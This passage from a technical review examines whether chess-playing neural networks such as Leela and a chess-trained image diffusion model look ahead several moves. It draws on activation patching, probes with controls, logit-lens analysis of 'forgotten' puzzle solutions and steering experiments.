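Patching the seventh move's target had a small effect in most groups. In puzzles labelled 1123456, where no other move lands on the seventh move's square, the probe for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

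The evidence for the seventh move is therefore much weaker than for the fifth, and the limit of Leela's lookahead is also uncertain. In some of these puzzles, Leela might not find the seventh move even when the position arose, which would lower the average effect. A clearer test would use only lines that Leela plays correctly to the end.

Success on long puzzles can't show how many moves ahead Leela looks, either. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested a larger Leela network, BT4, on checkmate puzzles without search. They used 20,000 puzzles of each length except the longest, for which they had 5,000.

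| Checkmate in | Moves in the line, both players | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 3 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 9 | 70.7% |

Accuracy falls steadily, with no sharp drop after the seventh move. But a network can find the first move of a nine-move line without representing the ninth, for example because driving the king into the open usually works. It also sees the new position before choosing each later move.

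### How one head handles several distances

Head L12H12 carries information from the third move's target square to the first's. Cruz set individual weights in this head to zero to see whether it does the same for later moves. It carried information from the fifth move's target square directly to the first's in the 11223 and 11234 groups, and from the fifth to the third in 11223 and 12223. In three of the seven-move groups, it carried a little information from the seventh to the first.

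The pattern has exceptions. In the 12334 group, the head mainly connected the third move to the first, although Cruz's account predicts a flow from the fifth. In the 12344 group, Cruz could not identify what the head did.

L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in other lines and has a significant effect only in puzzles longer than three moves. A result from checkmate puzzles may therefore not apply to a line that wins a pawn. In some groups, such as 12233 and 12234, no single head has a strong effect.

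### Finding puzzles with two good first moves

To test whether Leela follows more than one line, Cruz needed positions with exactly two promising continuations, called A and B below. Starting from about 4 million Lichess puzzles, Cruz applied these main conditions:

- Leela gave each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, Leela gave one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gave one third move at least 70%.
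- One of the two lines was the principal variation, which had to be three moves long and not end in checkmate.
- The first and third moves of the two lines had four different target squares.

Only 609 puzzles remained, about one in 6,700. Their labels have six digits, three for each line. In 123425, for example, the two lines have different first and third moves, but the opponent's reply goes to the same square in both.

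Cruz then looked for altered boards on which both first moves were still legal but Leela gave both much lower probabilities. As before, Cruz patched one square at a time, but now measured the log odds of both first moves.

Patching the target of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the target of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move too, most clearly in the groups where L12H12 usually matters. The published results cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles. The changes were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, and Cruz thinks this is largely because Leela's probability was already split between two moves.

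### Whether Leela compares the two lines

These results are good evidence that information about both third moves affects the policy. They are weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%. Anything that lowers the network's score for B will raise A's probability, even if A's score stays the same.

Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 40%, and all other moves share the remaining 20%. If patching lowers B's raw score by 1 and leaves the other raw scores unchanged, B falls to about 20% and A rises to about 54%. A rises only because the probabilities must sum to 100%. Cruz measured log odds, which this shift also affects, so the results don't show whether the raw score of the untouched move changed.

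This doesn't rule out search. A program can evaluate each line separately and choose the one with the highest score, and Leela might do the same inside its layers. If so, the score of B's first move must depend on how well B's line turns out. Patching in information from a board where B no longer works seems to lower that score. But a learned pattern that favours B only when a certain square is free for a later move could have the same effect. Cruz likewise says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

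The ablations also suggest that the network handles the two lines separately. When both lines had the 112 pattern, L12H12 carried information from each third move to the first move of the same line, with little flow between the lines.

Checkmates may be different. Cruz found no Lichess puzzle of this type in which Leela's top two moves both led to checkmate on the third move, so Cruz composed some by hand. In one of them, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Leela chose neither checkmate, although the head still gave some weight to the right squares. When Cruz changed the board to make other moves less attractive, Leela ranked the checkmates above them and the head gave those squares much more weight. A few composed positions can't show how common this is, and connecting two lines doesn't necessarily mean comparing their value.

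The informal test with two checkmates that Jenner described to Filan is more relevant here because it measured Leela's value estimate instead of its policy. A value estimate is a single number for the whole position, so the network has to combine information about the two lines to produce it. A policy can score the two first moves without combining this information.

### Tracing a move through the whole network

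Cruz tested squares and attention heads chosen in advance, while Lin and colleagues searched all of BT4 for anything that influences a given move. BT4 has 15 layers, like the network Cruz studied, but represents each square with 1,024 numbers instead of 768 and has 32 heads in each layer.

A single activation in such a network usually contributes to many unrelated calculations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues trained simpler replacements for the two parts of each layer, the attention heads and the part that processes each square on its own. Each replacement's output is a sum of *features*, with only 30 of 16,384 active on any square. The researchers named features by looking at the boards that activate them most, and checked some of the names against chess rules. One feature was active exactly where the opponent had a knight. Names for tactical features were less reliable.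 A feature named for squares where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate matched the rule 64.5% of the time it was active.

To trace a move, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the real network and measured the change in the move's probability. They kept the features with the largest effects, then linked any two if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than 10%. They call the result a *reasoning pathway*. The pathway can be incomplete because the replacement layers don't reproduce the original layers perfectly and were less accurate for attention in the middle layers.

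One of their examples is a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by checkmate by the rook on h4, as in the puzzle from the earlier study. The pathway for the knight move includes a group of features on h4 that represent an attack by the rook. A feature in the last layer then carries this information to g6. This supports the earlier account with evidence from a different Leela network, using a method that did not start by assuming h4 was important.

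The pathway also includes the fact that Black's pawn on h7 covers g6. This fits Jenner and colleagues' suggestion that the altered board may leave the opponent's reply unchanged, which would explain why both they and Cruz found that patching the reply had a weak effect.

Another example suggests that tests of single heads can miss information that several components carry. White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects that square. Three features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry the bishop's influence to h7, and removing any one of them has little effect. In the groups where Cruz found no important head, Leela may still look ahead using several heads.

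### Separate pathways for competing moves

BT4 ranks the checkmate second in that position. It gives a probability of 35.8% to a pawn capture, 28.8% to the checkmate and 26.1% to another queen capture. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's low probability partly to a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2. When they removed this feature, the probability rose to 90.6%.

Here the researchers also report the raw scores. The score for checkmate rose by 1.49, while the scores for the two alternatives fell by 3.05 and 4.19, so the automatic shift in probabilities can't be the whole explanation. However, the pawn is part of the current position, so the experiment shows that one fact about the board can affect several candidate moves in different ways, but not that the outcome of one line affects the score of another.

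Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the two most likely moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
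| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random sets of features | 0.17% | Less than 1 |

Features also affected their own pathway much more than the other. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, compared with 1.8% in the other pathway. The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning about different moves.

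This agrees with Cruz's finding that L12H12 mostly keeps two lines apart. But some separation follows from the network's design, because Leela scores each move from its own source and target squares. The higher overlap for moves with the same source fits this explanation. The lowest overlap is also hard to interpret, since a move that trails the favourite by at least 80 percentage points has a probability of 10% or less. Lin and colleagues focus their case studies on moves above 25%, where the measurements are less noisy.

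Each pathway also belongs to a first move and may not contain any later moves. The overlap figures therefore show that BT4 evaluates candidate moves largely separately, but not how far ahead it looks for each one. Tracing both first moves in Cruz's two-line puzzles would combine the two kinds of evidence. If removing the features for B's third move changed only B's raw score, the network would be evaluating the lines separately and comparing them only at the final step. If A's raw score also rose, the lines would be interacting earlier.

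## Controls for future-move probes, shown on an image model that plays chess

The main comparison for Leela's future-move probes was a copy of the network with random weights, which is easy to beat. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* uses stricter comparisons on an image generator that plays chess by drawing its move. The model looks ahead only modestly, if at all, so it is a good case for testing how much can be concluded from a probe.

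### How the model draws a move

The researchers started from Qwen-Image-2.1, a general image editor that follows written instructions, and fine-tuned it on pairs of pictures made from Lichess puzzles. Each pair contains a picture of the board and a copy with the best move marked, in blue on the square the piece leaves and in red on the square it lands on. A fixed prompt states whose turn it is and how to mark the move. The model never receives the rules or the names of the pieces.

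Qwen-Image is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. During training, the program mixes the marked board with random noise:

noisy picture = (1 − σ) × marked board + σ × noise

Here σ is between 0 and 1. The model receives the noisy picture and the clean, unmarked board, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the marked board. To get a move, the program starts from pure noise (σ = 1), removes it in 20 steps and looks for the strongest blue and red squares. An illegal move counts as wrong.

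At σ = 1 the noisy picture contains no trace of the answer, so the output with the smallest average error is a blend of all the plausible marked boards, weighted by their probabilities. After one step the picture therefore shows several faint moves at once, much like a policy. Suppose three moves have accurate probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The strongest mark after one step is right 50% of the time. The remaining steps pick one move at random, in proportion to those probabilities, so the final picture is right only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time.

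After training on three million puzzles, the image model found the right move in 62.5% of test puzzles after one step and 56.0% after 20. Copying the move from the most similar training position gave the right move in 18.6%. For the probes, the researchers used a weaker version trained on one million puzzles, which solved 31.8% with 20 steps.

### Probing for the next two moves

In one puzzle, White sacrifices the queen on f7, the black king moves to h8, and White sacrifices the queen again on f8. The image model draws only the first of these moves. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to find the squares of the other two moves, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up.

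The researchers stored the output of blocks 8, 16, 24 and 32 of the network's 32 blocks, at three stages of denoising, and averaged it into 4,096 numbers per chess square. A linear probe, the same for every square, then estimated the probability that the square belonged to the target move. Squares used by an earlier move didn't count, so in the example only f8 counts for the follow-up. They trained the probes on 20,000 puzzles that were new to the model and tested them on another 3,679.

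The score is average precision, which is higher when the probe ranks the target squares closer to the top. If a reply involves two squares and the probe ranks them 1st and 4th, precision is 1/1 at the first hit and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 75%.

### What each comparison rules out

The same kind of probe can score well even if the model doesn't look ahead, so the researchers also trained it on four other inputs.

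One control uses a description of the board that gives the side to move and, for each square, what stands on every other square. If this description predicted the reply as well as the activations do, the reply would be easy to guess from the pieces. As with the raw-board baseline in Sokoban, though, a more powerful predictor could predict the reply better from the same input.

Another control adds the true first move to that description. The model has to choose a first move anyway, and the reply is often obvious, such as a recapture, so a probe could read the chosen move from the activations and guess the rest. This comparison is demanding because it always supplies the correct first move, which the model finds in only about a third of puzzles.

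The researchers also probed the image editor as it was before chess training. That model can already distinguish a rook from a bishop by shape, so probing it tests whether good image features are enough for a probe to predict future moves. This is a stricter control than probing a model with random weights.

Finally, they paired the chess model's activations with the labels of a different position, a form of the scrambled-label check. This can expose a probe that memorises, as well as one that relies on general patterns in play, such as moves often landing near the king.

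| Input to the probe | Reply | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Board description | 32.1% | 38.0% |
| Board description and true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Image model after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

The paper gives no separate figure for the mismatched labels, unless its chance level is that figure. The chess model beats the best alternative by about 7 points for the reply and 6 for the follow-up, both well outside the statistical error.

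But the controls don't include the features from before chess training combined with the true first move. Adding that move to the board description raised the score for the reply by 8.8 points. If it did the same for the older features, they would reach 48.0%, level with the chess model. The increase might well be smaller, because the features and the move may overlap. For the follow-up, the same calculation gives only 42.4%, so the follow-up result is the safer evidence that chess training added information about later moves.

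Both moves were most readable at block 16, halfway through the network, but only four blocks were tested, so the peak could be some way to either side. Both were also readable at the first step, before the model had drawn anything. The score for the reply was 47.8% at that step and 46.9% by σ = 0.6. This fits with the model settling on its move early, but it also means a probe at the first step can draw on the whole blend of candidate moves.

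### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Is 47.8% a lot? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until we know two other numbers. The *floor* is what a predictor can achieve from a chosen set of simple inputs. The *ceiling* is the best that anything could achieve from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

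share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe correctly predicts the square of the opponent's reply 80% of the time in each of three hypothetical sets of games. The baseline is a simple rule that guesses that square from the board and the first move.

| Collection | Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all replies are recaptures | 78% | 98% | 10% |
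| Replies vary, but one is clearly best | 30% | 98% | 74% |
| Replies vary, and several are often equally good | 30% | 82% | 96% |

A score of 80% is weak evidence in the recapture games because guessing scores almost as high. In the last collection, 80% is close to the best possible score, since nobody can tell from the board which of several equally good moves a player will pick.

Garg proves that headroom can disappear in two ways. The floor rises to the ceiling when the answer hardly depends on anything the network would have to work out. If the input doesn't reveal what the network would need to know, the ceiling falls to the floor. In both cases, a probe would find almost nothing even in a perfect network.

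For the image model, the board with the true first move is a reasonable floor. If the ceiling is 100%, the probe closes about 12% of the gap between floor and ceiling for the reply and 10% for the follow-up. The true ceiling is probably lower because some replies are equally good, which would make these shares somewhat higher. Even so, the model does not hold most of the information about these two moves in a form that a linear probe can read.

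Garg's reanalysis of Othello-GPT shows that the share of headroom a probe recovers depends heavily on the choice of floor. In Othello, discs flip to the other colour when the opponent traps them. A predictor that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips gets 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty scored 74%, so it recovered −30% of the headroom above that floor. Against a simpler floor of 62%, based only on the square and the move number, the same probe recovered 33%. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe scored 99%, recovering 92% of the headroom above a floor of 81%.

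A probe on the activations can score low even when they add information, because the network may have discarded simple facts that the floor uses. Garg therefore also trained linear probes on the disc placements and the activations together. Adding the activations left accuracy at 77% for black and white, but raised it from 81% to 99% for "mine" and "theirs". A good next test for the image model would be a combined probe given the board, the true first move and the activations.

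Garg recommends comparing the raw scores when the headroom is tiny. With a floor of 98% and a ceiling of 100%, for example, a chance difference of one point changes the share by 50 percentage points. The method also doesn't test whether a network uses the information.

### Do the later moves affect the drawn move?

The researchers never changed the image model's activations, so the probe results are only correlations. They did change the boards, and when the player could win an enemy piece, removing that piece weakened the model's chosen move more than ten times as much as removing another enemy piece. In a larger test with the three-million-puzzle model, they altered one piece at a time. The model kept its move on 82.3% of boards where that move was still best, and on 35.3% of boards where a different move had become best.

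So the model responds to the right pieces, which a memorised answer would not do. But a network could do this by recognising that a rook is undefended, without representing the reply. To link the choice to the later moves, the researchers would have had to alter the activations the probe reads and check whether the drawing changed, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban plans.

They came closer with a video model, which draws the whole line, including the opponent's replies and the resulting boards. With a million training puzzles, the model found the first move in 41.7% of cases, compared with 33.7% for the same model trained to draw only that move. The researchers then replaced the drawn reply during generation with either the engine's refutation of the first move or a weak reply. The first move changed in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles.

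They conclude that the drawn future improves the model during training but that the model doesn't use it to choose a move. This seems likely, though the replaced frames still showed the first move as played, which may have made the model keep that move. The drawn replies also make poor checks. The drawn reply was the opponent's best in 51.4% of puzzles after a correct first move, but in only 28.6% after a wrong one. In what the researchers call "wishful thinking", the reply drawn after a wrong move left the model's side, on average, with a winning chance 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have.

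All of this concerns the video model's pictures. The image model's activations might still influence its choice.

### Chess models that break the rules on a readable board

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) studied a different kind of chess model, looking for a link between the information probes can read from it and the moves it makes. They trained 24 small language models on games written as lists of moves, such as "e2e4", without showing them a board. Linear probes on the last layer recovered the current position, often with over 95% of squares correct.

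They then had an adversary play White against each model. The adversary made only legal moves and won if the model made an illegal one or wrongly declared the game over. One version chose the move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Another chose the move that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the model relies on that board, steering it into positions where the board is wrong should cause many mistakes.

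The table gives the results for a model trained on ten million random games, which played legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games.

| How White chose its moves | Games in which the model broke a rule |
|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply most likely | 97.2% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| To make the probe's board most wrong | 54.1% |
| By the model's own preference | 17.2% |

The attack on the board misled the probe but caused fewer failures than random moves did, and the same was true of all 12 models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign of a weak causal link. The comparison is complicated by game length, because games averaged 44 moves under the board attack and 107 with random play. The model broke a rule about once in 81 moves under the attack and once in 158 with random play, so misleading the probe did seem to do some harm per move.

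Other results give more convincing evidence that how well a model stores the board is separate from how well it moves. The researchers trained a second version of each model together with its probe, which pushed the model to store the board clearly. For the model in the table, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to nearly 100%. The moves did not improve, and the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6% of games.

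They also checked the illegal moves that models made under the board attack. If a model acts on a wrong board, its illegal move should be legal on that board. In models trained on the three largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves were, depending on the model. In those trained on 500,000 games, 26% to 58% were, so some of these errors may well come from a wrong board. The test isn't conclusive, because a model can have every piece in the right place and still move one that is pinned to its king.

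Finally, they computed which small changes to the last layer would most affect the move prediction and the probe's board, respectively. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every model. Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular, so this result would be expected if the move and the probe's board depended on different parts of the activations.

### Why readable information may go unused

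*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe may find information "leftover" from earlier processing that no later step uses. This could explain much of the chess result, since Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. A model might use its representation of the board in the middle layers to work out a move and still carry a copy in the last layer, where changing it would have little effect. In Othello-GPT, editing the internal board did change the predicted moves.

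*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this pattern in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could easily read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. Patching the same parts in the middle layers did change it, although probes recovered little about the count there. The Sokoban ResNet showed a similar mismatch. For the chess image model, a peak at block 16 therefore doesn't show that later moves matter there, or at all.

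A probe can also pick up information that is only correlated with what the network uses. If the image model represents that a black rook is undefended, this helps it choose a first move. It also helps a probe predict that a later move will land on the rook's square, even if the network hasn't represented that move. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true statement. They found that the features closest to the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour, and that telling them apart requires an intervention.

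The experiments with adversarial games concern the present position, so they don't show that the future moves a probe can read go unused. Future moves are in one respect more likely than facts about the present position to affect the choice of move, since a network trained only to choose moves has little other use for them. But they are also easier to confuse with information about the current board, because the board determines much about the next few moves. One way to test whether the image model uses a future move would be to patch the follow-up's square at several blocks, using two boards that differ by a single piece and have different follow-ups. If this changed the drawn move, and patching other squares did not, the model would be using the information.

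## When Leela's look-ahead, evaluation and chosen move disagree

Leela's policy and value estimate come from the same 15 layers. If the network plays the first move of a forced checkmate because it has worked out the mate, its value estimate should also indicate a win. If it plays the move because similar moves have usually worked, the estimate could be much lower. In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, p.b. (2024) used this idea to test whether Leela calculates.

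### Patterns that span several moves

The objection behind the test first came up in the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues. In their example, a knight sacrifice on g6 works because a rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network might have learned from many similar positions that the sacrifice is good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook or queen can reach the h column. Over time it would also learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4.

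A network that applies this pattern has to represent whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would lower the knight move's probability even if the network had never followed the line move by move. According to p.b., Jenner's experiments can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle, because they show that the network has the information but not how it got it.

The difference should appear in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game had contained a piece blocking this checkmate. A network that relied on the pattern would still sacrifice the knight when the bishop could block, but one that followed the line would detect the block, because it could combine things it had learned separately, such as how bishops move and what stops a check.

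Jenner doesn't think there is a clear line between learned patterns and search. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It could learn that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6, which would also cover captures on g6 by other pieces. Each step makes the rule more general, and the most general version is a plain search algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because some of its attention heads do the same job across a wide range of positions. The reply was that the objection holds even without a clear line, because it requires only that some networks clearly use patterns alone and would still produce the same patching results.

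The two also discussed a thought experiment. Someone trains a network to choose moves and to predict whether a position is a forced mate, but removes one type of checkmate from the examples for the second task only. The network still learns to play that checkmate. If it looks ahead, it can follow its own moves to the final position and recognise the mate, but if it relies on patterns, it should miss the mate because it has never seen this type labelled as one. Jenner expected the network to recognise a narrow type despite the missing examples, but was less sure about a broad type, such as all mates on the back row. The result would also depend on how much computation the two tasks share. In Leela they share almost all of it, so a success could come from shared patterns or from look-ahead.

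### The composed puzzles

Comparing Leela's moves with its value estimates requires no retraining. For this comparison, p.b. collected 193,704 chess problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers make these problems hard to guess, and the positions look unlike ordinary games, so a network that had only learned common patterns should struggle with them.

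Many of the problems used invented rules. Removing these and checking the solutions with the engine Stockfish left 54,424 problems, all with White to move and win. In many of them, White is so far ahead that almost any move wins, and the challenge is to find the quickest mate, which Leela was never trained to do. The final test therefore used only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of these, White can force checkmate within nine of its own moves.

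Leela chose the winning move in slightly more than half of the puzzles, but its value estimates barely reflected this. The estimated probability of winning was around 40% for the mates it solved and around 30% for those it missed, whereas a player who had found the mate would be almost certain of winning.

Two other patterns pointed the same way:

- Leela solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, and its estimated chance of winning did not fall with length. A person who calculates finds long mates harder and is less sure of them.
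- The estimate depended heavily on material, meaning the total worth of each side's pieces. When White was far enough behind, the average estimate fell to zero, even in puzzles that Leela solved. A forced mate wins however many pieces White has lost.

The result for length is the weakest of these. The post suggests that shorter mates have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer moves to fit the idea into. If so, the effect of length can't be separated from that of difficulty, and the trend is weak evidence about look-ahead. The larger Leela network that Lin and colleagues tested did get worse on mate puzzles from ordinary play as the mates got longer.

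The longest mates are also a poor test of limited look-ahead. A mate on White's fifth move takes nine moves, counting both players, and Cruz found little sign of look-ahead beyond the seventh move. Leela could therefore look ahead as Cruz describes and still miss the end of such a line. The short mates are harder to explain this way. A mate on White's second move takes only three moves, well within the range where Jenner's team found look-ahead, but the estimates for solved mates stayed near 40% there too.

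### A right move for the wrong reason

Jenner replied that these puzzles are probably so hard that Leela often fails to analyze them correctly, and that it gets many first moves right largely by "luck", meaning that the move looks natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins. The value estimate would then be low because the network has not found the win, and the result would not be evidence about positions where it has.

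His own team had tried to avoid such cases by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. If luck explains the results on the composed puzzles, he predicted, the weaker network should also give their first moves a fair probability, and patching should have smaller effects on those puzzles than on his team's set. He offered to test both predictions.

p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected a different complaint, that the filter would pick out exactly the puzzles that networks of this type are bad at. This is a fair worry about the composed puzzles as well, since composers also choose positions that defeat intuition.

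By the end, Jenner disagreed with the post less than its title suggests. The post concedes that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on patterns and general look-ahead occasionally helps. It still rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength. Jenner found "ruling out" too strong for a test on such unusual puzzles, but thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of that strength. He also expected most of Leela's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

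The test compares two outputs, so it can't show what happens in the network's intermediate layers. Sandmann and colleagues examined those layers and found many puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at some point but then drops below another move.

### Reading a move from an unfinished computation

Each of Leela's layers computes an update for every square and adds it to that square's list of numbers. Because the lists keep roughly the same format throughout, researchers can stop after any layer, pass the unfinished lists to the part of the network that scores moves, and see which move scores highest. This method is called the *logit lens*, and the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020.

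The lens has to be modified for Leela because Leela also rescales its lists after every addition. Sandmann and colleagues set the updates from all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling, so that the lists arrive in about the form that the scoring part normally receives. Their lens has no trained parts. Some other versions include a small converter trained to reproduce the network's final output, which would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues were looking for.

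A tournament tested whether the lens gives meaningful moves, with each player using the policy from a different layer. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| All 15 layers | 2268 |

Playing strength rises steadily with depth, so the lens's output is not just noise. But the middle layers' moves are only at a beginner's level, and up to that point the layers' move rankings bear almost no resemblance to the final one. When a middle layer ranks the right move first, the basis for that ranking may be no better than a beginner's.

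In one of the puzzles, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next move. The table follows three moves through the network.

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 (correct) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.01% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
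| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| All 15 layers | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The correct move already has the highest probability after layer 0, which is too early for much look-ahead. Almost all the remaining probability goes to other queen captures, so the network seems to favour captures in general. By layer 12 it favours the correct capture and gives the others almost no probability, which is better evidence of calculation. Two layers later its top move is the queen's retreat to c8, which loses.

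### Which puzzles count as forgotten

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases *forgotten puzzles*. They searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for positions where Leela ranks the correct first move highest after some layer but not in its final output. The other conditions were much like those in Jenner's study, so the set again contains only puzzles whose lines Leela can finish after the first move. They found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the same filter and that Leela solves. They saw the same effect in four other Leela networks.

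The label "forgotten" covers a range of cases. In one puzzle, the correct queen sacrifice ends at 35.99%, only 0.13 percentage points behind the move that beats it. In another, a rook sacrifice falls from 88% after layer 10 to 12% at the end, but the two rook moves that overtake it are quite reasonable and lead to roughly equal positions.

Leela sometimes loses the correct move before the last layer. The correct move ranks first in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13, but in 63.4% after the last layer's attention heads. The heads therefore restore more solutions than they remove, and the layer's final step, which processes each square separately, then discards them.

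Even in puzzles chosen for their difficulty, the last layer as a whole still corrects more choices than it spoils. The correct move ranks first after layer 13 in only 76.7% of the puzzles that Leela solves. Across the two sets, the last layer therefore corrects about 5,500 choices and spoils about 3,800.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

When the researchers repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles, the results were similar on average to those for the puzzles Leela solved. The tests were still possible because the final policy gives the correct move some probability. In the queen puzzle, the correct move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0% when the researchers removed the single attention weight that links the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

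Look-ahead could play no part in many puzzles despite these averages, so Sandmann and colleagues also checked puzzles individually. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target had more effect than 95% of the same patches on random squares. They found it in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that they could patch cleanly, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

Information can be present in the model and affect its output without determining its move. The researchers therefore took the 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13, and checked whether that move still ranked first when they removed attention weights.

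| What they removed | Correct move lost first place |
|---|---|
| The weight from the third move's target to the first's, in head L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The same weight in both L12H12 and a second head, L13H3 | 44.4% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |

The correct move has a median probability of only 39% at this depth, so its lead is often narrow and even the controls sometimes displace it. By comparison, 44.4% is a large effect from two weights. The researchers treat this as a lower limit because the same information can travel by other routes.

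They conclude that look-ahead works normally in forgotten puzzles and that the model computes the solution but doesn't use it. This is convincing for a good share of the puzzles. In the rest, the correct move may appear in the middle layers mainly because of a bias toward captures and checks, with look-ahead adding only a little support. The objection about multi-move patterns also still applies to these tests.

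### A preference for quiet moves

Of the 8,648 forgotten solutions, 76.9% are checks and 77.9% are captures, but Leela chooses a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the lines, meaning that the player is at some point down in material compared with the start, and 45.6% of the lines end in checkmate.

The 87.3% overstates the contrast, because the filter that uses the weaker network already selects for sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, which gives a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones.

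Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers have a built-in preference for safe play. To measure it, they used terms from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016 whose programmers wrote separate formulas for things like king safety and threats. For each layer's policy they calculated

preference for a concept = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the concept after the move).

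Suppose a position has two moves. A quiet one improves the player's king safety by 20 units, and an attacking one reduces it by 10. A policy that gives the quiet move a probability of 30% and the attacking move 70% has a preference for king safety of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1. If the probabilities are reversed, the preference is 11.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. This is consistent with a preference for safety, but the late layers also play much better chess, and better players overlook fewer threats. The shift alone isn't enough to tell whether the network favours cautious moves in every position or whether they result from evaluating ordinary positions correctly.

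### Pushing the network towards risk

The researchers next changed the preference and watched what happened to the puzzles. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that concept. They averaged this over 10,000 positions from ordinary play to get one list of 768 numbers, and added a multiple of it to all 64 squares:

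new activations = old activations + α × typical length of the activations × direction.

The best setting reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela. It used α = −0.5 after layer 13, a large change because the added vector had half the magnitude of a typical activation vector. The share of puzzles solved in the general set rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, as the network newly solved 519 puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. It also recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set.

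Several controls support the result. The researchers tried many settings, so the best one might have scored best by chance. To check this, they chose the strength on a random half of the general set and scored it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. When they also chose the concept and layer this way, the score stayed at 92.3%, and all 200 runs picked a concept related to safety. They did not use the forgotten puzzles to choose the setting. Fifty random directions, tuned in the same way, had far less effect than the best safety concepts.

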